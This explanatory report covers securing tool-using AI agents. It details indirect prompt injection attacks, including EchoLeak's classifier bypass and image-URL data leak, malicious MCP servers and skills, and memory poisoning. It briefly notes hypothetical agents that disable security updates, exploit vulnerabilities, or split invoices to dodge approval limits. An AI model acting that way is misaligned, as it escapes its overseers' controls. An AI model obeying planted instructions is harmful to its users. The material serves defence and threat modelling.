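# Securing AI agents that use tools and credentials: threat models, national guidance and threat-intelligence sharing

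## How AI agents use tools and credentials

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, with little human intervention. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Most services require proof of identity, so the agent also needs credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens. Securing an agent largely means controlling what those credentials allow and who can influence how the agent uses them.

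Governments and standards bodies are still working out how to limit agents' access. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to give an agent "least privilege" when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Least privilege means only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national agencies in May 2026, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now.

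### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to search their mailbox for this month's invoice from a supplier and pay it if it matches the purchase order. The agent has three tools: mail search, the order database and a payment system.

Ordinary software surrounds the model and first assembles its context, a body of text containing the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. The model responds with a structured request that contains the name of a tool and the arguments for it, here "mail search" and the supplier's name. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models never run anything themselves. The surrounding software extracts the arguments, runs the search and sends the result back to the model, along with the original messages and the model's earlier output. The model might then request an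 order lookup, and after that a payment. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

The credential is used in the middle of this loop. The model needs only a description of the mail tool and its results, so the mailbox password or token can stay in the surrounding software, which attaches it to the call. The mail service receives a request with a valid credential, but the request need not show what text led the model to propose it.

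The loop has several points at which ordinary code, or a person, can check an action:

- After the model proposes a payment and before anything runs, the surrounding software can compare the payee and amount with fixed rules, or ask the employee to approve.
- A gateway on the network between the agent and the service can block the call.
- The payment system can refuse it, because the credential does not cover that action.
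- When a result comes back, the software can inspect it before adding it to the context.

If a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit the stale approval later, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a check at each call. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where one request from a customer's software can set off several searches before any response comes back. The customer usually learns about these calls only after they have run, so it cannot check each one beforehand.

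### Instructions and data in one stream

When the mail search returns the supplier's invoice, the email's text joins the employee's request in the context. The language model processes both as sequences of tokens, which are word fragments, unrelated to the access tokens described below. David C explains why this differs from ordinary software in a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

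The comparison is with databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. If a poorly written web application inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database execute it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the visitor's text as an instruction.

A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data at that level. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, places instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

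Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. In David C's view, these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not inherently make, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. That is a forecast, and research continues, but nobody designing an agent today can assume that the model will make the distinction correctly every time. David C offers a useful measure of what is at stake, which is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By this measure, the invoice agent, which can send money, is a greater risk than a model that can only give a CV a bad score.

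### Credentials, tokens and scopes

A credential is a secret that proves to a service who is making a request. The simplest way to let a program act for someone is to give it that person's password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program must store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs for as long as the password is valid. The owner can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at any one of those programs exposes everything the password protects.

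OAuth, a standard edited by Hardt, replaces the shared password with an access token, a credential that grants stated permissions (its scope), usually for a limited time. In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The person logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues a token to the printing service. The printing service presents the token with its request, and the photo site serves the request only if the token is valid.

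If the invoice agent's mail token allows reading but not sending, the agent cannot use it to send mail, no matter what the model has read or what tool calls it generates. The mail service enforces this limit, so text in the model's context cannot change it.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, whose weakness is that they work for anyone who presents them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* makes the same point about API keys, the fixed secrets that programs often use to call a service, and adds that these keys give broad access with no scope. The post also describes keys and tokens stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that can read files may find them there.

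### Whose account the agent uses

In security engineering, a principal is a person, program or agent that a system recognizes as a separate identity with its own permissions. An agent can send requests to a service under its user's identity, an account shared by several agents, or its own identity.

The easiest option to set up is for the agent to use the employee's account. The agent runs on the employee's laptop under the employee's login, or the employee types a password into it. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call the general arrangement impersonation, where one party acts with another's rights and the service cannot tell the two apart within those rights. A token can narrow the rights, but with a shared login or password the agent can do whatever the employee can. If the agent makes a payment, the service's log records that the employee made it. NIST objects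 that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards who did what.

A shared service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Several agents may use it, or one agent may use it on behalf of a whole department. The account then needs enough permissions for every task that anyone might request, so an employee who is not allowed to see the payroll might be able to get it by asking the agent. The log records the account but does not identify the agent or employee behind an action. If the operator suspects one agent and revokes the credential, every agent that uses it loses access.

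An agent with its own identity is a separate principal, so when it works for an employee, the token can name both. Jones and colleagues call this delegation: the agent keeps its own identity, and the service treats it as the employee's representative, with some of the employee's rights. The service can set tighter limits for the agent than for the employee, and the operator can shut off that one agent. NIST and the joint guidance both favor separate identities. These take more work because someone has to register each agent and issue its credentials. NIST also acknowledges that consumer-facing services may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when people share their passwords with it.

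A separate identity shows who acted and with what permissions, but not whether the employee wanted the action. For example, a properly registered agent with a valid token can still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP is an open standard, so a company can write one connector for its service that any compatible agent can use. Its maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

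The protocol divides the work among three components. The host is the application that works with the model and holds the conversation. A server is a program that offers a particular service's tools. The client is a connector inside the host that connects to exactly one server. It requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and input formats, which the host can put in the model's context. When the model proposes a call, the client forwards it to the server, which runs it and returns the result. This is the same loop as before, with a standard interface between the host and the tools. MCP relies on OAuth for permissions, as Booth and colleagues note.

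Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), most of the responsibility for security falls on the host. The host keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the information it needs, and must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. According to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce this consent requirement, so applications that support MCP can differ widely in how much they check. Clients must also treat a server's descriptions of its tools' behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server, because those descriptions come from outside. The July 2026 version made it easier to build authorization into a gateway, because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header and the gateway can authorize the call without parsing the rest.

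The same version dropped the sessions that linked one call to the next. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. The Model Context Protocol guidance on tools cautions that such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's permission every time. This distinction is decades old in computer security.

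### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (October 1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler record statistics on how people used the language. It wrote these to a file in its own directory, and the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

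Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The code had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not refuse to write to its own directory, because that directory had no name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. A rule against writing to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

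Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not have helped.

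An agent on a powerful shared account is in almost the same position as the compiler. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider with no special privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

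Someone without an account can also misdirect the invoice agent. Text in the supplier's email, or in a forgery of it, can change the payee, so that the agent uses the employee's authority to pay someone a stranger chose. Capabilities help less here. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent produces its next tool call from everything in the context at once, and no reliable label shows which sentence was responsible. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model than on keeping hostile text away from it.

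### Three dangers to keep apart

One way an agent's access can do harm is through a confused deputy attack, in which someone else steers the agent. The credential is genuine and the agent uses it from its usual location, so the log looks normal, which can delay discovery.

An outsider who steals an agent's bearer token for a payment system can call that system from another machine, bypassing every check in the software around the model. Only the payment system's own checks and any limits on the token still apply.

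An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker present. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. NIST describes agents that try one path after another toward a broadly worded goal and may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an abandoned credential in the process. A filter that looks for malicious text won't catch these cases because they don't involve any.

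These dangers can combine, for instance when an attacker manipulates an agent into disclosing its own token. Tight permissions reduce the damage from all of them, but the other remedies differ. Revoking the token after a database is deleted stops a thief from using it again, but it doesn't remove a poisoned document that the next agent will read or correct a badly specified task that the same agent will resume with a new token.

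## How attackers take over or misuse an agent

An attacker can misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them by influencing something the agent relies on, such as the material it reads, its tools, its stored memory, another agent, or the requests it accepts from users. These attacks work in different ways and leave different traces, so a defense that stops one may do nothing against another.

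The evidence for these attacks is uneven. Criminals have published malicious tools disguised as useful ones, and ordinary companies have tried to plant entries in assistants' memories. EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack from 2025, worked against a widely used Microsoft product, but there is no sign that anyone used it except the researchers who found it. The examples below of attacks through a trusted second agent, or by a user with few permissions, are scenarios that the national agencies invented as illustrations. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), a community that publishes free security guidance, includes several of these attacks in its top ten risks for agents.

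### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection requires only that an agent read text the attacker wrote. Email makes this easy, since anyone can write to an employee whose agent searches the mailbox. The attacker can also put the text on a web page that the agent's search may turn up, or in a document that somebody shares or attaches. Programmers' agents read code repositories, where an outsider may be able to put text in a comment, a bug report or a file of setup instructions. The user may never see the text, or may see it and find nothing odd.

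Suppose the invoice agent searches the mail and finds a forged supplier email that mentions a new bank account. The model treats the new account as part of its task and proposes a payment to it. The surrounding software then submits the payment using the employee's credential.

The agent's tools determine what an attacker can gain, such as money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that monitors email and downloads malware after reading a phishing message. An agent that can read confidential files can leak them if it has any way to send data out.

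The payment log looks normal after the attack, so the best evidence is the hostile text and a record of what the model read before it proposed the payment. An email usually stays in the mailbox, but the owner of a web page can change it after the attack. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

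### EchoLeak: stealing data with one email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Only a company's own employees can use its Copilot. To answer their questions, it searches their mail, files and chats and adds what it finds to the model's context. Anyone can send those employees an email, though, and that was all the attack needed. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how it worked:

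1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognize injected instructions, to keep such text away from Copilot. The researchers phrased theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material. The researchers had made this more likely by covering many common office topics in one long message.
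3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends out the address with the data inside it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

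Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, although someone still has to ask Copilot a question. The attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and any files or messages it had retrieved.

Very little would have alerted the victim. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compare what the employee sees to a broken link or image. The email also told the "recipient" not to mention the email, so that Copilot's answer wouldn't cite it as a source. The clearest record of the theft would have been on the attacker's server, which would have logged a request with the stolen data in the URL.

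Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak against a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw was publicly disclosed on June 11, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The discoverers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, whereas Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page notes that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Even if that setting would have blocked the attack, it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with mail from customers and suppliers.

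The data leaked through the software that displayed Copilot's answers. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a review of its tools alone might have missed this route. Anyone assessing an agent therefore has to look at what happens to its output as well as at the tools it can call.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source makes a large language model (LLM) use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it. This is the same confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

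### Tools that mislead, imitate or turn malicious

The attacker controls a malicious tool's description, its code or both. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. For example, a dishonest publisher could describe a currency converter as a necessary step before any payment, and so receive the details of payments that need no conversion. A tool can also return instructions in its results, which enter the model's context just as an email would. An investigator would look for calls that the task didn't require, and would need a saved copy of the tool's description from that time.

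"Squatting" means publishing a malicious tool under a name identical or similar to a legitimate tool's. A publisher can also release a harmless version first and add malicious code in an update. The postmark-mcp case involved both.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on the public software library npm, was stealing its users' email. Koi said the developer had copied Postmark's own code from another site and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server there.

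The first 15 versions of the email tool worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied the developer on every outgoing email. If an agent used the tool to send a password reset, for example, the tool sent it to the right person, copied the developer, and reported success. The model had no sign that anything was wrong. A prompt-injection filter would not have caught the change either, because the harmful line was in ordinary code that the model never saw.

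The scale is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* put the total at a little over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, and dated the malicious version to September 17. The two download figures can both be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week, which would leave little time for the package to become the established tool that Koi described. Still, the malicious code worked and was publicly available, and anyone who sent mail through that version leaked copies of it.

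Victims could find evidence in their email logs, as blind copies to an unfamiliar address, and in their records of installed packages. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. This stopped new installations, but existing copies would keep forwarding mail until their owners removed them. Koi and Postmark also advised users to replace any credentials that had passed through email in the meantime.

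### Malicious extensions for OpenClaw

The largest documented case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can extend with "skills". A skill is a package of written instructions for a new task, often with some code. Users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, and an installed skill has broad access to the computer it runs on.

In February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. About two weeks later, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share found to be malicious fell from about 12% to under 8%.

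The attackers disguised most of these skills as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers or other popular utilities, and gave more than two dozen of them names resembling ClawHub's own. In professional-looking documentation, they told users to first install another program, which was malware. On a Mac, it could collect saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other machines. The Windows version recorded keystrokes. The attackers used the agent mainly as bait, and a person who followed the instructions by hand would have suffered the same harm.

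A few skills made more direct use of the agent. Koi found two with working search functions for a prediction market, but running an ordinary search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another claimed to report the weather while sending out the agent's configuration file, which may contain credentials.

ClawHub responded by running automated scanners on every skill. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two delivered malware that steals information, and a third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process.

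The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, called money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and other financial services. Each time someone used it, its instructions required the agent to first download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the referral links on that list, which carried the publisher's tracking. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without changing the skill itself, so approving one version and blocking all updates would not have protected a company.

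The other, letssendit, had many users' agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new digital token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls the scheme a "pump-and-dump", in which promoters inflate a price and then sell.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These criminal campaigns targeted real users of a public marketplace, but Koi and Unit 42 counted the skills, not the victims. Unit 42 suggests looking for network connections that a skill's documentation doesn't explain. Deleting a skill may not be enough, because some of the early ones set up scheduled tasks that kept the computer in contact with the attacker's server after the skill was gone.

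### Planted memories

An injected instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a fresh context. But many agents have a memory. After a session, the agent or a separate program saves facts and preferences that may be useful later. Before a new session, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the user's request. An attacker who gets a false entry into this memory can influence later sessions that have nothing to do with the injected text.

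*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. An attacker sends an email that falsely suggests the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

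Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. The system has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and then act on it. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

A defense at any stage can therefore break the chain. In the tests, the attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and could not see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. The full chain still worked in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behavior that used a separate memory program.

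Laboratory results like these show what purpose-built attacks can do. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an earlier proof of concept that poisoned the long-term memory of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. According to Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, the attack used a malicious web page, and the stored instructions could affect unrelated later sessions.

Yang and colleagues tested whether some ways of organizing an agent's memory are safer than others. They gave agents series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and added hostile text to a single tool result in each series. The five memory systems they compared ranged from lists of extracted facts to networks of linked notes. Attackers could poison all five, though the effects varied considerably. When the researchers had another model refine the hostile text for a particular memory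 system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

The tests also show why a planted memory can be hard to remove. A memory system may rewrite the attacker's text or keep only a fragment, so a search for the original wording can miss it. If the agent acts on the entry, it may save a record of what it did, which creates new entries with the same false preference. Deleting only the original leaves these behind. To remove them all, an operator needs to know which session produced each entry and which later sessions used it.

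Outside the laboratory, the known attempts have come from marketers. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks it to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making these buttons is advertised as a way to get recommended by AI.

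These requests reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside text could follow them. Users can check the assistant's saved memories for entries they don't recognize, and security teams can search email and web logs for such links.

Microsoft saw real attempts, but its examples of harm, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves by following bad investment advice, are hypothetical. How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on Copilot. But defenses against ordinary injection don't fully cover the problem, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

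### Trusting another agent

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents. Amazon's Bedrock service, which Unit 42 has also studied, supports this. Splitting up a job can improve security. For example, a company could have one agent read the supplier's mail and allow only a second agent, which never reads the mail, to make payments.

This arrangement fails if the second agent accepts everything the first one reports without checking it. Suppose an attacker forges an email giving a new bank account for a supplier. The mail agent accepts the change and includes the account number in its summary, which the payment agent treats as trusted. Nothing in the summary shows that the number came from an outside email. The attacker can therefore use the payment agent's credentials without contacting that agent directly.

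The national agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent. Attackers may also be able to alter or replay the messages between agents, or pose as one of them with a stolen key or token.

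An investigator has to work backwards from the payment, through the message that prompted it, to whatever the mail agent had read. Each agent may log only its own part of the work. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, which would make that chain easier to follow. They present these cases as scenarios of how such an attack could work, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

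### Asking an agent for what one may not do

A user with few permissions can misuse an agent that has broader ones by asking it to act, like the insider in the previous section who had an agent delete firewall logs. The user controls only the request, which arrives through the normal channel and need not contain any trick. The agent carries it out with its own permissions.

The agencies mention two common mistakes that make misuse possible: giving a calendar assistant access to everyone's meetings instead of just the user's, and letting an email assistant write to any inbox. A junior employee using the calendar assistant could learn who is meeting the company's lawyers, perhaps without realizing that this information was off limits.

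The calendar service's log will show that the assistant looked up a meeting, which it does routinely. The operator can trace the lookup to the employee only if it keeps a record of which user made each request to the assistant.

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The calendar assistant would then see only what the employee making the request can see. The rule would also limit prompt injection, because an agent that had just read a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger. But the invoice agent could not work in its present form, because it has to read a supplier's email and then make a payment, which the supplier has no right to do. A person or a separate check would have to authorize the payment.

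### Why filters and training have not ended injection

Prompt injection is hard to filter because hostile text can look just like legitimate text. Real suppliers change their bank accounts and email to say so, and the wording of such an email may not show whether the sender has the right to make the change. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier for a similar reason, since its instructions could pass for a request to a human colleague. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks to train classifiers on, while attackers can vary the topic, tone and language endlessly. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can always reword their instructions.

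Training the model and marking outside text as data are meant to make the model less likely to obey hostile text that gets past a filter. David C reports that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed. If the defenses stopped 99% of attempts and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can improve their odds by learning from failures. Pulipaka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both automated this process by using one model to rewrite hostile text based on how earlier versions had performed.

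David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which is almost 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, better default settings and programming methods made such attacks rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their software. Recovery could be harder than it was with SQL injection, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries.

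There is a reasonable case that better models will solve much of the problem anyway. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, but an experienced accountant doesn't pay just because a stranger demands it. The accountant judges who may ask for what, and a model might learn to do the same without any built-in separation between instructions and data. Models already differ widely. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in a set of 200 that targeted the assistant's actions. This gap suggests that how developers build and train a model matters.

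The same tests give less reason to think that models automatically become more resistant to attack as they improve in general. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than 97% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.5, was at least as easy to fool. Ravia argues that Copilot's underlying model was vulnerable partly because it was good at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Newer models may do better, but in November 2026 Yang and colleagues could still poison every memory system they tried, with agents running on the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna.

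Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. Fifteen successful attacks in 200 might be tolerable for an assistant that recommends restaurants, but not for one that can empty a bank account. People make mistakes too, so banks limit what any one employee can approve. Even a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have sent its users' mail through postmark-mcp, because the theft happened in the tool's code, after the model had used the tool correctly.

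## Drawing up a threat model for one agent

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what could harm it and how, and which defences are in place. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, uses the four questions that security teams have long asked about ordinary software: what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. The guide mentions several formal methods, including MAESTRO, which covers agents, but follows none of them, partly because they can put newcomers off.

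For a single agent, these questions lead to seven steps:

1. List the agents in use, including any that this one depends on.
2. Write down each tool the agent can call and what the credential behind it allows.
3. Mark every place where material from outside can enter.
4. Name the possible attackers and what each of them can do.
5. Trace the paths from each entry point to some harm.
6. Rank the paths by how bad the harm is and how hard it is to undo.
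7. Give each path a control and a named owner.

A threat model for one agent starts with what the agent's credentials allow, because a team needs to know that before it can tell what an attacker would gain.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts-payable department uses an agent that can read suppliers' email, look up orders, change suppliers' bank details, and prepare payments for a clerk to release.

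The company's inventory lists a second agent, which reads suppliers' quotes and creates purchase orders. It belongs in the threat model because the accounts-payable agent relies on those orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a registry of trusted agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The last rule gives employees a reason to register their agents, since unregistered ones won't work.

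The team then lists the tools and what each credential allows:

- Mail search can read the department's shared mailbox but can't send anything.
- Order lookup can read every purchase order.
- The supplier register tool can read and edit every supplier's record. The company wanted the agent to correct addresses, but the same credential covers bank details.
- The payment tool can prepare a payment but not release it. A clerk releases the day's payments each afternoon.
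- A memory program saves notes about suppliers for later sessions.

The team marks email and its attachments because they come from outside. It also marks the order database, which looks internal but contains descriptions that the purchasing agent copied from suppliers' quotes. It marks the saved notes too, because the agent may have based them on an email.

The possible attackers have different abilities. A stranger can send the agent email. Someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can reply in an existing thread from the right address, and knows what the company owes. An employee can ask the agent to make changes that their own account doesn't allow, and a tool's publisher can alter its code. A thief who has the agent's payment token can use it without going through the agent. The team also lists "no attacker", since the agent might cause harm by itself.

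To trace the paths, the team takes each entry point for outside text and asks which lasting actions the text could influence. Three entry points (email, order descriptions and saved notes) and three actions (changing a supplier record, preparing a payment and saving a note) make nine combinations to check. The team then works backwards from the harms it fears most, which helps it find paths that don't depend on hostile text, such as malicious code in a tool.

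### The five worst paths

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Classifying each action separately can be misleading, though. A clerk can restore a supplier's old bank details in a minute, but if a payment goes out first, the company may never recover the money. The team therefore ranks whole attack paths. It uses likelihood only to break ties, because it has no reliable figures on how often attackers try each path.

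| Path | Harm | Can the company undo it? | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier email, forged or sent from a hijacked account, leads the agent to change bank details | Every payment to that supplier until someone notices | Rarely, once the money has left | The agent can only request a change; a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file | Head of supplier records |
| A false invoice arrives, and the agent assures the clerk that it matches an order | One payment, possibly large | Yes before release, rarely afterwards | The payment system itself compares the payee, amount and order | Accounts-payable manager |
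| A tool's publisher adds malicious code that uses the agent's credentials | Stolen price and supplier data, altered records | The records yes, the theft no | Fixed tool versions and a separate credential for each tool | IT security |
| An email plants a false note about a supplier in the agent's memory | Wrong payments in many later sessions | Partly, if someone finds every affected note | Saved notes can't change the payment rules | The agent's developer |
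| With no attacker, the agent splits an invoice to stay under an approval limit | Payments that nobody properly approved | Usually, if the supplier is honest | The payment system adds up all payments for an invoice | Financial controller |

The bank-details path comes first because a single email can divert many payments. If the company pays a supplier $200,000 a month and the supplier complains after 45 days, the company could lose about $300,000.

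Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details would help, but a person could still make the change or payment on its advice. OWASP describes an attack in which an email makes an AI office assistant show the attacker's bank details in place of a vendor's, and the user then pays the attacker. In a similar example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a false entry in an assistant's memory leads it to declare a supplier payment safe, and a finance employee approves it. The clerk therefore needs to see the actual order and bank records as well as the agent's summary.

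Approval also becomes less reliable when reviewers have too much to approve. In OWASP's threat model of an agent that handles employees' expense claims, an attacker gets the agent to send reviewers thousands of minor requests, until they approve fraudulent ones without checking them. A clerk who checks 20 changed bank accounts a week can phone each supplier, but may stop phoning anyone if every corrected address needs confirming too.

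### A procurement agent with too much access

In a hypothetical example from the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool and gains the power to approve payments.

The accounts-payable agent is safer in one respect, because it only prepares payments and a clerk has to release them. But its tools could cause the same problem. Suppose it also used a small program to convert PDF invoices into text. If that program ran alongside the other tools and had access to their credentials, malicious code in it could edit the supplier register. The team should therefore consider everything a tool can reach, as well as its intended job.

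Other agents also relied on the procurement agent's output, so a threat model needs more than a list of the agent's own tools. At the manufacturer, somebody might later build a cash-forecasting agent that reads the accounts-payable agent's notes. A false note could then affect decisions about borrowing, even though nobody had changed the accounts-payable agent. The threat model needs to record who uses the agent's output, and its owner needs to hear about new users.

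### What the catalogs catch and miss

A catalog of known threats can help a team find paths it has overlooked. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues that teams need a shared vocabulary because without one they often miss security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers most of the table. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list its entries:

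- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The malicious tool and the false note each fit an obvious entry in the list. The entry on people's trust covers the clerk who believes the agent's assurance, whom a software-focused team might forget. The bank-details path is harder to place because it begins as a goal hijack, continues as tool misuse and depends on excessive privileges. A team that works through the list one entry at a time might fix one part of this path and consider the whole path closed.

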